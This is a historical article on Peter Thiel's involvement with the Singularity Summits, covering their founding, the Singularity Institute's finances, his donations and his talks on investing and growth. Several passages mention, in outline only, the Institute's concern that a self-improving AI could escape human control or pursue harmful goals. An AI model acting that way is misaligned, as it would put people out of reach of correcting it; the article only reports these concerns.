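# Peter Thiel and the Singularity Summits, 2006–2012

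## What were the Singularity Summits, and what part did Thiel play in starting them?

The Singularity Summits were seven annual public conferences on advanced artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies, held from 2006 to 2012. Five were in the San Francisco Bay Area and two were in New York. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit, ran the series. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded the payments company PayPal, gave the Institute money, appeared on stage at four of the summits and is usually described as a co-founder of the series. In December 2012 the Institute sold the conference to Singularity University, a separate education organisation that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had co-founded with Peter Diamandis. The Institute also agreed to give up its own name, and at the end of January 2013 it announced its new one, the Machine Intelligence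 Research Institute (MIRI, 2013).

The Singularity is a hypothesised point at which machines become more intelligent than people and change becomes too fast to predict. Speakers at the summits used the term in different ways. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, reported a talk in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Institute, sorted these uses into three schools. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge held that nobody can foresee a world containing minds greater than ours, just as nobody can see past a black hole's event horizon. Kurzweil predicted from the exponential improvement of information technology that, before 2050, people will have merged with it so thoroughly that they become superintelligent. The mathematician I. J. Good described a feedback loop in which an intelligence uses technology to improve intelligence,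 then uses the gain to improve it again. Yudkowsky pointed out that such a mind, if sped up a million-fold, would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds. He thought the three ideas supported but did not require one another.

Good's loop, the "intelligence explosion", was the one that worried the Institute. If a machine can improve itself past the point where anyone can correct it, its starting goals matter a great deal. The Institute used the term "Friendly AI" for advanced AI designed so that its goals stay good for people. In 2001 Yudkowsky described it as "goal architectures for benevolence" in a notice preserved as the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*.

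### The Institute and Thiel in 2005

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Institute in July 2000. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the Institute's tax returns stated that its purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The Institute launched a programming language, Flare, in 2001 and cancelled it in 2003. That year, Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the Institute needed an executive director. Tyler Emerson took the post in March 2004, and the Institute moved from the Atlanta area to the Bay Area in February 2005.

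The institute was still tiny. It raised $35,000 in a three-month fundraising drive in 2004, according to *Singularity Institute* (2011), an encyclopedia article. In late 2005 its staff consisted of Emerson, advocacy director Michael Anissimov, and a few researchers, including Yudkowsky.

Outsiders could also easily misread the Institute's aims. Under Fight Aging!'s blog post about the first summit, *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a commenter named Kip asked why people who feared the Singularity were working to bring it on. Kip quoted the Institute's website, which gave its mission as "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity". Emerson answered that some of the site was four or five years out of date, and that the real intent was to find out whether Friendly AI was feasible and, if so, to build it. He was not confident that an intelligence explosion would turn out well.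 The Institute's side of the thread also listed what it needed before it could hire first-rate researchers: "knowledge, skills, contacts, awareness, legitimacy". A public conference at a famous university was a fairly direct way to get the last three.

At the time, Thiel was rich and had a growing reputation for spotting things early. eBay had bought PayPal in 2002 for $1.5 billion. He ran Clarium Capital, a San Francisco hedge fund that bet on currencies, commodities and distressed debt, and he was Facebook's first outside investor. He had two Stanford degrees, in philosophy and law. In December 2005 he began matching other people's gifts to the Institute, and on 13 February 2006, three months before the first summit, he joined its board of advisors.

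That was a coup for an organisation of this size. The Fight Aging! post, which treated the Institute as a model for longevity campaigners, credited Emerson with turning "a force-of-will personal venture" into a professional group, and said the cachet of Thiel's name among wealthy people was hard to overstate. Emerson wrote in to share the credit, saying that Thiel had become involved partly because he was impressed by the Institute's vision "and especially by Yudkowsky's work".

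### Stanford, 13 May 2006

The first summit was a free one-day event in Stanford's Memorial Auditorium. The Institute announced it on 13 April 2006 jointly with the university's Symbolic Systems Program, which teaches students about language, information and intelligence in people and machines. *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* (Yudkowsky, 2006) forwarded the press release to a mailing list that day and urged readers to reserve quickly. *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (michaelroyames, 2006), an event listing, gave the hall's seating as around 1,800.

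Officially, the Institute was one of six co-sponsors. The others were Thiel's Clarium Capital, Kurzweil's website KurzweilAI.net, the biotechnology company United Therapeutics, a design studio called MINE, and the Stanford Transhumanist Association, a student group that advocated using technology to extend human capacities. The Symbolic Systems Program hosted the event. When the Fight Aging! post called the Institute the principal driving force, Emerson replied that this was "partially accurate", but "this isn't an SIAI event -- it's a Stanford event".

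The arrangement had an obvious attraction for a nonprofit in search of legitimacy, and it shaped the tone of the announcement. Todd Davies, the programme's associate director, promised a range of views, including those of people who thought the Singularity unlikely, or dangerous and undesirable. The bill bore that out:

- Kurzweil, the keynote speaker, asked whether the Singularity would arrive gradually or suddenly. He expected computers to pass the Turing test, a test of whether a machine can pass for human in conversation, by 2029.
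- The philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke on existential risks, meaning risks that humanity is destroyed or its future permanently ruined.
- Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, took up the chance that networks of superminds would eclipse humanity within decades.
- Bill McKibben, an author sceptical of the whole enterprise, appeared from Maine as a life-size 3D projection, with a talk called "Being good enough".
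- Sebastian Thrun, head of Stanford's AI laboratory, described the self-driving car with which his team had won a $2 million government prize.

Other speakers included Yudkowsky, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology pioneer Christine Peterson, the novelist Cory Doctorow, and the futurists Max More and John Smart.

Thiel moderated the 2006 summit with Emerson and opened it with Davies and Emerson, according to the list of recordings in MIRI's *Singularity Summit*. The list includes no separate talk by Thiel that year. A speaker's notice before the event, the Foresight Institute's *Reserve now for Summit with Drexler, Kurzweil, Hofstadter, Thiel, Jurvetson, etc*, also listed him as moderating a panel with the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson.

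*Short attention span theater* (2006), an eyewitness account, records that Hofstadter used his own cartoons to rebut Kurzweil's prediction that people would upload human minds to computers, and that Doctorow photographed the audience from the stage. In *Is the singularity near?* (2006), a blogger who also attended found Kurzweil, Hofstadter and Thrun worth hearing, but noted that Thrun said little about the Singularity itself. The blogger had trouble seeing "much 'science' in these ideas" and agreed with Hofstadter that the subject needed far more rigorous discussion. The printed programme defined the Singularity as Vinge did, as a horizon beyond which models of the future stop giving reliable answers, while the keynote speaker used his own definition, a period of very rapid change.

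### Who founded the series?

Later accounts disagree about who started the summits. MIRI's page credits MIRI, Kurzweil and Thiel. Singularity University (2012) credited the Singularity Institute in the first paragraph of a press release, and Kurzweil and Thiel further down. Another account names Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Thiel. All of them leave out Emerson, who had claimed credit in the news release for the second summit, *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*. Emerson (2007) said that too few scientists understood the issues, "which is why I have created the summit".

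That is hard to reconcile with his insistence sixteen months earlier that the first summit was Stanford's. Most likely, Stanford had a real but formal role, and only in 2006. That role was already getting less notice by September 2007, when IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007), a transcript of one of the Stanford talks, credited the Institute as host and left the university out.

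The documents from 2006 are a better guide than later accounts because they predate the series' success. In the April announcement, Davies and Emerson were the press contacts for the two organisations behind the event. Kurzweil was the keynote speaker and Thiel a moderator, and the sponsors included Kurzweil's website and Thiel's hedge fund. The announcement described neither man as a founder or organiser. Singularity University had a reason to put Kurzweil first in 2012, because he was its chancellor.

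Thiel can fairly be called a "co-founder" if founding a conference includes lending it his name, sponsoring it and appearing on stage before anyone knew whether people would come. There is little evidence that he had the idea or organised the event. *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence* (Abate, 2007), a *San Francisco Chronicle* preview of the second summit, called him "a principal backer", which is probably more accurate.

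### The seven summits

From 2007 the Institute was openly in charge. The table sets out the whole run; dashes mark missing details.

| Date | Place | Attendance | Ticket | Thiel on stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2006 | Stanford, Memorial Auditorium | about 1,800 seats; no headcount | free | introduction, moderator |
| 8–9 September 2007 | San Francisco, Palace of Fine Arts | 600 to 1,000 | $50 | welcome, talk, panel |
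| 25 October 2008 | San Jose | – | – | none |
| 3–4 October 2009 | New York, 92nd Street Y | over 800 | $498 | talk, two panels |
| 14–15 August 2010 | San Francisco | – | – | none |
| 15–16 October 2011 | New York | – | – | talk |
| 13–14 October 2012 | San Francisco, Nob Hill Masonic Center | – | – | none |

The attendance figures are rough. Bailey, covering the 2007 event for *Reason* magazine, counted "600 or so". Omohundro (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007*, gave about 1,000, including more than 40 media outlets. Steve Omohundro was a speaker and sat on the Institute's advisory board, so the lower number may be safer, though Abate had reported before the event that more than 700 people would come. MIRI's page gives the usual attendance as over 800.

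Emerson said that the Institute had kept the 2007 ticket price to $50 to draw a large audience, when an event of this kind would normally cost hundreds of dollars. Two years later, a weekend ticket in New York cost $498, according to Myers (2009) in *Machine Intelligence*, a report for *Forbes*. Myers also met two hedge fund managers who had flown in from London.

Thiel was most visible in 2007, when he was master of ceremonies, gave a talk on financial markets and sat on a panel. That year's summit began at his San Francisco townhouse. Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'*, an interview that Bailey conducted between sessions, opens with perhaps 100 guests drinking wine there. Thiel missed 2008, returned for a talk and two panels in 2009, missed 2010, and spoke for the last time in 2011. The 2012 programme had a session for Thiel Fellows, young people whom his foundation pays to pursue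 projects outside university, but Thiel himself was not on it.

The programme gradually moved away from AI. Nanotechnology had a place at Stanford, but the 2007 theme was "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity", and most of the talks kept to it. In 2008 Esther Dyson spoke on personal genomics and Diamandis on prizes for innovation. By 2009 the Singularity Institute's *The Singularity Summit* (2009), the press release for the New York event, announced experts on forecasting, venture capital, consciousness and life extension. The philosopher David Chalmers was to discuss mind uploading, and Aubrey de Grey the ethics of extending the human lifespan. The Institute also broadened its description of its purpose, from "the study of safe advanced AI" in 2007 to the study of "the benefits and risks of advanced technologies" in 2009.

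Much of the 2010 summit was about neuroscience and regenerative medicine, with talks on brain-machine interfaces and on a strain of mouse that regrows tissue. Economics was prominent in 2011, when Tyler Cowen presented his thesis that growth had stagnated and then debated it with the Institute's president. At the last summit, in 2012, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman took questions, Steven Pinker spoke on the history of violence, and Temple Grandin spoke on different kinds of thinking. Judging by their titles, only about seven of that year's 17 recorded sessions were about machine intelligence.

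Part of this drift coincided with a change of management. Emerson was executive director for the first three summits and left in early 2009. Michael Vassar became president that February. He was the contact for the 2009 event and moderated Thiel's panel with Yudkowsky and de Grey. The New Atlantis reported that he began by asking when each of them had first wanted to change the world. Institute staff told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that Vassar wanted to organise good thinkers to work on important problems other than AI.

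Amy Willey, later Amy Willey Labenz, took over the practical work. She had arrived as an intern in September 2009, became chief operating officer in April 2010, and was executive producer of the last three summits. In February 2011, the Institute gave GiveWell a list of its full-time employees, which had four people on it, including her. A two-day conference with about 25 speakers was a large annual project for a staff that size.

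## How much did Thiel give, and who paid for the summits?

Thiel's foundation gave the Institute $1,627,000 in total, according to *Top Contributors*, a donor list that MIRI updated in April 2026. Only about $475,000 of Thiel's giving has a clear date: $100,000 in the winter of 2005–06, $125,000 in 2007 and roughly $250,000 in the year before February 2011. Very little of it can be shown to have gone to the summits. From 2007, ticket buyers and sponsors helped pay for them, and by 2010 the event was about covering its costs.

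### The first matching challenge

In a matching challenge, Thiel offered to add a dollar for each dollar that others gave the Institute, up to $100,000. The drive ran from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006, according to Timelines, and other donors gave enough to use up the whole match, so the Institute received $200,000 in total.

In two months, the other donors gave nearly three times the $35,000 that the Institute had raised in its three-month drive in 2004. Some of them would presumably have given anyway. Small gifts also helped legally, because a US nonprofit normally has to draw a good part of its support from many people to remain a public charity. A wider base of small donors therefore lets it accept more from a very large one.

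### What Thiel gave in 2007

In May 2007 the Institute announced a second challenge, for $400,000. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) passed on a notice from "Tyler", presumably Emerson, that Thiel was backing it. Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* (2007) called Thiel the funder, but the announcement it quoted thanked "our matching fund donors", in the plural. A later profile, Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, credits Thiel with half of the $400,000 in matching funds, which would be $200,000.

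The Institute's tax returns suggest a smaller sum. US nonprofits file a public financial return, Form 990, each year. Brandon Reinhart, a reader of Yudkowsky's forum LessWrong, went through the Institute's returns for 2002 to 2009 and published the results as *SIAI—An Examination* (Reinhart, 2011). For 2007 he found $125,000 from Thiel, $123,000 from Robert Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell.

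Most likely, $400,000 was the target for the whole drive, and matching donors supplied $200,000 of it. Thiel's half of the match would then have been $100,000, close to the figure in the returns. Thiel's and Cartmell's gifts also add up to exactly $200,000, though that may be a coincidence. A full match of $400,000 would have brought in $800,000, which seems unlikely. In a February 2008 blog post, Tom McCabe, who later wrote *Singularity Summit 2010 in San Francisco to Explore Intelligence Augmentation* (McCabe, 2010), put the Institute's fundraising for 2007 at "over $500,000".

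Alternatively, the drive may have fallen short, or Thiel may have paid part of a larger pledge in another year. In any case, $125,000 is the safer number for 2007 because it comes from a tax return.

### Later gifts and the $1.6 million total

Thiel's gifts in 2008 and 2009 are harder to establish. Forbes (2009) reported in October that Thiel had donated more than $100,000, which was true but low, because his first two gifts alone came to $225,000.

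In February 2011, Institute staff told Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell that they had brought in $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year. They said $250,000 of it came from Thiel, which would be between 36% and 50%. These were rough spoken estimates, and Willey emailed afterwards that receipts had been $631,794 in 2009 and would be higher for 2010. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a summary of the Institute's returns, lists $756,002 in donations for 2010. If all of Thiel's $250,000 arrived in that calendar year, it was about a third of that total.

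Some of Thiel's money may have come through another match. In late 2010 he gathered wealthy people from Silicon Valley to meet eight unusual nonprofits, including the Institute and Singularity University. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes* reported that the Thiel Foundation would match each guest's gifts up to $1,000 per organisation. The reporter guessed that 200 people were there, so the Institute could have received at most $200,000 from the match if every guest gave it $1,000. The real sum was probably far lower.

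By 2010, other people were also offering to match donations. *The last days of the singularity challenge*, a comment thread, records that the Institute met a $100,000 goal in that year's challenge with the help of matching donors. That December, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Edwin Evans offered to match up to $125,000.

About $1.15 million of the $1,627,000 total is undated. Timelines dates the end of Thiel's support to 2015, so some of that money probably arrived after the Institute had sold the summits. It would be a mistake to count the full $1.6 million as conference funding, or even as money the Institute had while it ran the summits.

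The $1,627,000 total may overstate what Thiel gave. MIRI counts "matching funds leveraged" in its figures for current donors and does not explain whether it does the same for past ones like Thiel. If it does, he gave less. MIRI also credits the foundation rather than Thiel personally, although the accounts of the early gifts name Thiel. The foundation was still a major donor, one of only 12 that MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists as having each given at least $500,000.

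These were small sums for Thiel. ProPublica's *The Thiel Foundation* lists the foundation's yearly spending from 2011 but doesn't name recipients. The foundation disbursed about $45 million from 2011 to 2015. Even if the Institute received the entire $1,627,000 in those five years, it got less than 4% of what the foundation disbursed.

### Paying the bills and funding the organiser

"Thiel underwrote the summits" could mean that he paid a summit's bills or that he funded the organisation that ran it. Evidence of direct payment exists only for 2006. His hedge fund, Clarium Capital, was a co-sponsor that year, though the encyclopedia article *Singularity Institute* names Thiel himself instead. The article also says that the Institute planned to use the money from the first matching challenge for the Stanford summit, more full-time staff and another research fellow. It puts attendance at 1,300.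 Admission was free, so sponsors and donors must have covered the cost, but how they divided it is unknown.

After that, Thiel's known gifts went to the Institute in general. Emerson's notice about the 2007 challenge described a long-term research programme, and the announcement promised to expand "research, education, and outreach". Outreach could include a summit, but it could also include many other activities.

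| Year | Thiel's dated gifts to the Institute | Known summit finances |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $100,000 | free entry; Clarium among the co-sponsors |
| 2007 | $125,000 | cost $101,577; tickets $50 |
| 2008 | – | tickets and sponsorships |
| 2009 | – | weekend ticket $498 |
| 2010 | about $250,000, in the year to February 2011 | tickets $485 to $685; programme revenue $158,891 |
| 2011 | – | programme revenue $282,134 |
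| 2012 | – | programme revenue $295,086 |

Programme revenue is money that a nonprofit earns from its activities, here mainly summit tickets and sponsorships.

### Did the summits pay for themselves?

Ticket sales almost certainly did not cover the cost of the 2007 summit. Reinhart found that the event cost $101,577, spread across several sections of the Institute's return. He also wrote, mistakenly, that entry was free until 2008. Emerson had advertised the 2007 summit at $50, and Reinhart noted that the Institute's programme revenue began that year and came entirely from the summit.

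Tickets at $50 could have raised $30,000 to $50,000 from an audience of 600 to 1,000. Sponsors and the Institute's general funds had to cover at least another $50,000. To break even on tickets alone, Emerson would have needed to charge about $100 each with 1,000 people, or $170 with 600. Thiel's $125,000 that year was more than the whole event cost, and some of it may in effect have covered the shortfall.

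By 2009 the price was ten times higher. If 800 people had each paid $498 for a weekend ticket, the Institute would have taken in $398,400. That is an upper limit, because speakers and reporters usually get in free and others get discounts. It is also implausibly high, because it would have been 63% of the Institute's total receipts that year, including donations.

The 2010 summit gives a better idea of what people paid. McCabe advertised tickets at $485 until 1 July, then $585, then $685 from August. Students got $100 off, and anyone could get $100 off for each non-student they referred who paid full price. These discounts could be combined, so a student who referred four people by the end of June could attend free. People who had given the Institute $1,000 or more also got a discount.

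Programme revenue for 2010 was $158,891. Even if all of it came from ticket sales, that equals only about 328 tickets at $485, the lowest standard price, and the ballroom had 1,100 seats. Either many people paid far less than $485, or the Institute recorded some of the ticket money as donations. The second is quite possible, since McCabe told buyers that a ticket was a tax-deductible donation.

McCabe also told them that "almost all" of the ticket price went to research and academic work. If the event only just broke even, that can't have been true of the average ticket. It might have been nearly true of one extra ticket, because a hall costs about the same whether a seat is full or empty.

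Reinhart dated the first surplus to 2010. He did not yet have the return for that year, and in his April draft, *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), he had written that the summit was "roughly breaking even". He had been talking to people at the Institute and probably took the claim of a surplus from them. Staff had already told Karnofsky that the summit was "(slightly) revenue-positive", and in August the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) described it as "beginning to yield a profit". These statements agree, but they all come from the organiser and none gives an amount.

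Revenue rose by 78% in 2011 and by another 5% in 2012, then fell to $1,203 in 2013, after the sale. The fall is good evidence that nearly all of the revenue had come from the summits, although the Institute also ran two rationality camps in 2011 and would probably have reported any fees for them on the same line of its tax return. ProPublica's summary does not list summit costs separately for these years, so the profit is unknown.

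It is also unclear whether staff counted their own time when they called the event revenue-positive. Willey, who produced the last three summits, earned about $50,000 a year. If Willey spent half of that year's work on the 2010 summit, the $25,000 in salary would have wiped out a 15% surplus.

Timing was also a problem, because a conference organiser has to commit to a hall before most people have bought tickets. In its plan, the Singularity Institute wanted lines of credit to smooth out the "recurring cash-flow pinches" that came from making payroll and renting event spaces. Reinhart calculated that its reserves would not last a year at the current rate of spending, and the Institute had reported a theft of $118,803 in 2009, more than the entire 2007 summit had cost. Willey had uncovered the theft as an intern, a month or so after the New York event. If a summit had lost money, the Institute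 would have had to cover the loss with donors' money. In that sense, the summits depended on Thiel and the other large donors even in years when tickets and sponsorships covered the costs.

### The summits as a way of raising money

The summit's direct profit was minor. A 10% surplus in 2010 would have been about $16,000, and Thiel gave nearly 16 times as much, $250,000, in roughly the same year.

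Reinhart argued mostly from the summits' indirect benefits. He said that publicity would help later fundraising, and that people who met at the event would go on to fund or solve problems together. If the summit covered its own costs, any donor it brought in was a bonus. This is plausible, since people who can spend $498 on a weekend futurism conference are good prospects for donations.

But most of the large donors whose routes to the Institute are on record came to it by some way other than the summits. Thiel began giving five months before the first summit. Staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the Institute's ideas, found none, and became a donor. According to Timelines, several larger donors first came across the Institute through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction that Yudkowsky began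 publishing in 2010. Staff also said that their visiting fellows programme had "almost paid for itself in terms of donations".

The summits attracted people who were still making up their minds. In June 2010, a GiveWell blogger who did not consider the Institute a strong opportunity for donors planned to attend that year's summit anyway and encouraged interested readers to go too. Such interest could take years to lead to donations, if it ever did.

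The Institute relied on a few donors. Reinhart had expected to find a broad base of small donations and admitted he "must have been out to lunch". The three big gifts of 2007 came to $323,000, well over half of the year's fundraising if McCabe's figure is about right. In the draft, Reinhart called the Institute "heavily dependent on donations from Peter Thiel" and thought it could not have provided its services without Thiel's initial support. In the final version, he wrote more generally of "heavy reliance on major donor support".

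Thiel's $250,000 made a large difference to the Institute's finances in 2010, although the figures do not support the idea that he gave more than everyone else combined. The Institute took in $270,229 more than it spent that year. Without his money, the surplus would have been about $20,000. The Institute also sought much smaller sums. In 2011, Louie Helm, who coordinated fundraising help for the Institute, asked LessWrong readers to push its Facebook donation page from $9,606 past $10,000.

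Reinhart nonetheless judged the Institute's use of money "highly efficient". He singled out the summit as a particular success and wrote that losing it "would be a blow to ensuring a safe future". He was open about his methods and corrected errors as readers found them, but he was reading nonprofit tax returns for the first time. The Institute also did not itemise its programme costs in much detail, and he asked it to do so.

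Reinhart's argument for efficiency is better than his argument for impact. He could tell from the tax returns that the summit was not draining the budget, but not whether it reduced any risk from AI. For that he relied on attendance, online viewers and press coverage. He conceded that the conference was difficult to evaluate because so many of its benefits came later. When he started, he had no affiliation with the Institute and had never given to it, but by the time he published he had decided to donate. MIRI now lists his contributions at $50,050.

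## What did Thiel argue on stage?

Thiel gave three full talks at the summits, all about economics. In 2007 he told investors to bet on a good Singularity, in 2009 he warned that it might come too slowly, and in 2011 he complained that society had turned against technology. He said surprisingly little about the Institute's worry that an AI could escape human control.

### 2007: how to invest in the Singularity

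Thiel spoke on the Sunday morning of the second summit, under the title "Financial markets and the Singularity". He started from the idea that people underestimate the chances of very good and very bad futures, which he thought were much more likely than a bell curve would suggest. The Singularity would either bring "the biggest boom ever" or probably "blow up the whole world", according to *Peter Thiel Explains How to Invest in the Singularity*, a news report from the summit.

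Thiel also argued that nobody can invest in the end of the world. If you put all your money into gold coins and hid them in a remote place, there would be nothing left to buy, and "some humans or robots or something else" would probably have taken the gold. Axios' *How to invest in the singularity* quotes him as saying in a video that someone who correctly predicted the end of the world would "still not make a lot of money". He concluded that investors had to bet on the good outcome, ideally on whoever brought the Singularity about, because he expected "one entity or one company or one team" to become worth more than everything else put together.

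An example with invented numbers shows how the logic works. An investor has $100 to put into either government bonds or shares in an AI company, and the payoffs are as follows:

| Future | Bonds | AI shares |
|---|---|---|
| Ruin | $0 | $0 |
| Ordinary growth | $110 | $60 |
| Great boom | $110 | $1,000 |

Suppose that, if the world survives, the chance of a great boom is 10%. With no risk of ruin, the shares are worth 0.9 × $60 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $154 on average, against $110 for the bonds. These averages fall to $77 and $55 with a 50% risk of ruin, and to $15.40 and $11 with a 90% risk, but the shares are still worth 1.4 times as much as the bonds. A risk of ruin *r* multiplies every asset's average payoff by (1 − *r*), so it doesn't change which asset is the better choice. The same is true for risk-averse investors, since ruin leaves them equally badly off whatever they hold.

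This is correct, but it proves less than Thiel wanted, because the shares beat the bonds only if the chance of a boom is above about 5.3%. If it were 2% instead of 10%, the shares would be worth only $78.80 on average in a surviving world. The risk of doom is therefore not a reason for or against the aggressive bet. To justify making it, Thiel needed his claim that people underrate the chance of a huge boom.

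The argument also requires the ruin to be total, because gold or farmland could be worth a great deal after a war that left some markets working. And the risk of ruin still matters when choosing between investing and spending, since someone who expects the world to end soon has a good reason to spend the money on a holiday now.

### Were the booms of the past bets on the Singularity?

Thiel thought that investors had been making these bets for decades without knowing it. Conventional theory predicted that better information would make markets smoother, but he saw 25 to 30 years of growing booms and busts. In the 1980s, Japan was at the cutting edge of technology and had a national "fifth generation" AI project. He said that at the 1989 peak its stock market was worth more than all the others combined, though the usual estimate is a little under half of the world total. He also cited the collapse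 of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 and the dot-com crash. He saw all three as wrong bets on the Singularity, or on a proxy for it such as globalisation. He concluded that most such booms would turn out to be fake, but that either "one of them is going to be real" or the world would end.

This was the weakest part of the talk. Speculative bubbles are centuries older than computers, and Long-Term Capital Management had mostly bet borrowed money on small differences between bond prices, which has little to do with machine intelligence. If globalisation counts as a proxy for the Singularity, almost any boom does. Thiel also had no method for picking the real one. His best guess was that it would be something nobody expected, which is hard for investors to act on.

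He developed the idea in "The Optimistic Thought Experiment", a 10,000-word essay that the Hoover Institution's journal *Policy Review* published in 2008. He replaced the Singularity with globalisation. In passages reproduced in the blog post *Peter Thiel's Optimistic Thought Experiment*, he defined a "secular apocalypse" as any world in which capitalism fails, whether through human extinction, fascism or anarchy. He argued that investors have to ignore those worlds and price assets as if things will go well. This is roughly how a possible apocalypse might lead to financial bubbles, according to a summary for other investors in *Apocalypse and Bubbles*. Thiel called the whole modern period the Great Boom, and said it was either not a bubble or "the final and greatest bubble in history".

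The wider definition of ruin weakens the argument, because people living under fascism still own assets, some worth more than others. Foresight Institute's *Peter Thiel on technology and globalization* quotes Thiel describing the good future as a narrow path between worldwide anarchy and tyranny. An investor might reasonably want some protection against either outcome.

### Why the investor's argument fails for a donor

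A donor to the Institute was trying to change the odds of ruin, which an investor takes as given. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the risk of ruin is 20% and a gift to safety research would cut it to 19%. The choice between bonds and shares would stay the same, so an investor could ignore the gift. But everyone's chance of survival would rise by one percentage point, which could be worth far more than any return on the shares.

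Large investors can also change the odds, because funding an ambitious AI company may speed up its work. This could matter for Thiel, who later invested in the AI company DeepMind, though it hardly matters for someone buying a few shares.

Thiel reasoned differently about giving than about investing. In his interview with Reason at the 2007 summit, he said he gave to worthwhile causes for which there were "no market-based mechanisms". Their benefits were spread across all of humanity and might take 20 to 40 years to arrive, too long for a company. The causes were also too unconventional for governments and universities. He called the Institute "a great example" and said he wanted to make sure the path of technology was "positive rather than negative".

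In the same interview, though, he wanted everyone to develop technology faster. Bill Joy, a former chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, had proposed that people give up AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology as too dangerous. Thiel called this "not even wrong". He argued that if virtuous people stopped, evil people would build the technologies instead, and only "a totalitarian world-state" could stop everyone. He thought it was better for free countries to "hit the accelerator really hard".

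That is a reasonable reply to Joy, but it assumes that the main danger is who builds the technology. The Institute feared that nobody knew how to give a self-improving machine good goals. If the Institute was right, a free country that built such a machine first would have the same problem as the Chinese military, and accelerating would leave less time to solve it.

### 2009: what if the Singularity comes too slowly?

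At the New York summit, in a talk called "Macroeconomics and singularity", Thiel asked the audience which of seven threats worried them most. *Singularity Summit Coverage* (Notaro, 2009) lists them as Iranian nuclear weapons, biotech terrorism, unfriendly robots, a totalitarian world state, global warming, runaway nanotechnology, and a Singularity that does not happen soon enough.

A New Atlantis reporter in the room estimated that about 30% of the audience raised their hands for biotechnology, 20% for war in the Middle East, 15% for totalitarianism and only 10% for killer robots, although the Institute running the conference existed to prevent something similar. About 30% chose a slow Singularity, to much laughter and applause, and Notaro raised a hand for it "with all seriousness". The figures are one person's guesses, and "Skynet", the reporter's shorthand for the robot option, may have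 made it sound sillier than the Institute's actual concern. Kurzweil, not usually a pessimist, told the audience that same day that unfriendly AI was the biggest threat to humanity.

Thiel sided with the 30%. He said that several decades ago Americans had expected to become rich and bored, but real wages had been flat since 1973 and people worked longer hours. In *Singularity Summit 2009*, Khan (2009) summarised the talk as arguing that economic projections may be wrong to assume that new technology will raise productivity and therefore growth. Thiel told the audience to look at the science fiction of the 1950s and notice how little had changed.

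This led to his account of the financial crisis that had begun two years earlier. All credit is a claim on the future, so lenders and borrowers are relying on growth. For example, a country might owe a fixed sum equal to one year's income, due in 25 years. If its economy grows by 3% a year, its income will have doubled by then and the debt will equal about half a year's income. At 1% growth, the debt will still equal more than three-quarters of a year's income. If growth is only 1% and enough people have borrowed expecting 3%, some of them can't pay. Thiel therefore called the crisis a technology crisis rather than a housing or credit crisis, and said that global stability depended on a "Good Singularity".

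A commenter on the New Atlantis report disputed the facts, writing that pay, including health insurance and other benefits, had risen dramatically since 1973, and that average annual working hours had fallen from 1,888 to 1,792 by 2008. That weakens the claim of total stagnation, although growth could still have fallen short of what borrowers expected.

The reporter had a more basic objection. He thought that arguing we must grow because we have already promised to was like claiming that a pair of threes beats a flush because you have already allocated your winnings to next month's rent. He asked Thiel what would happen when growth reached its limits. Thiel said there might be another collapse like the recent one, and people would deal with it then. Afterwards, the reporter wished he had asked why it was so crucial to speed up innovation if collapse was coming anyway.

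Thiel could have answered that a later collapse is better than an earlier one, and that a richer society can cope with it more easily. But the reporter was right about the central weakness, which is that needing growth does not make it possible or safe. Lenders could also reduce excessive debt by writing some of it off, which would be painful but would not require a superintelligence.

Thiel made similar arguments in answer to other questions. When someone asked what would happen if only the rich got the new technologies, he said he was more worried that nobody would get them. He saw no role for government in innovation. According to Notaro, he also warned that capitalism in crisis turns into totalitarianism, not freedom.

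### The forecast of no more bubbles

Thiel also predicted no more bubbles for twenty years. He said people had become too aware of them, so the economy would either boom continuously or stay in a bust. In his 2007 talk, he had expected nearly the opposite, that booms and busts would grow larger.

He seems to have dropped the forecast within months. Khan, in *Peter Thiel thinks we're in irrational exuberance, crazy edition*, recalled the prediction and contrasted it with Thiel's interview in *Wired* the following January. By then markets had rallied, and Clarium had lost money by betting the wrong way. Thiel said investors were back in "a zone of irrational exuberance", perhaps worse than the dot-com boom because "there's no story about the future". Clarium's losses gave him some reason to call the rally irrational, but he couldn't have believed that and still thought bubbles were over.

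Later events also counted against the forecast. US shares rose for almost eleven years from March 2009, which fits "boom continuously" fairly well. But Bitcoin reached nearly $69,000 in November 2021 and fell below $17,000 a year later. Although the twenty years run until 2029, a single bubble before then is enough to make a forecast of no bubbles wrong.

### The panel with Yudkowsky and de Grey

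Later that day, Thiel, the Institute's best-known donor, joined de Grey and Yudkowsky, the Institute's leading thinker, on Vassar's panel. They could have argued about whether AI was coming too fast or too slowly, but according to The New Atlantis, they talked mostly about themselves.

Thiel said he had always wanted to be an entrepreneur, and that once he found out about the Singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world". Yudkowsky said that once he saw there was a problem, it never occurred to him not to. De Grey gave up on becoming a great pianist because the world already had plenty.

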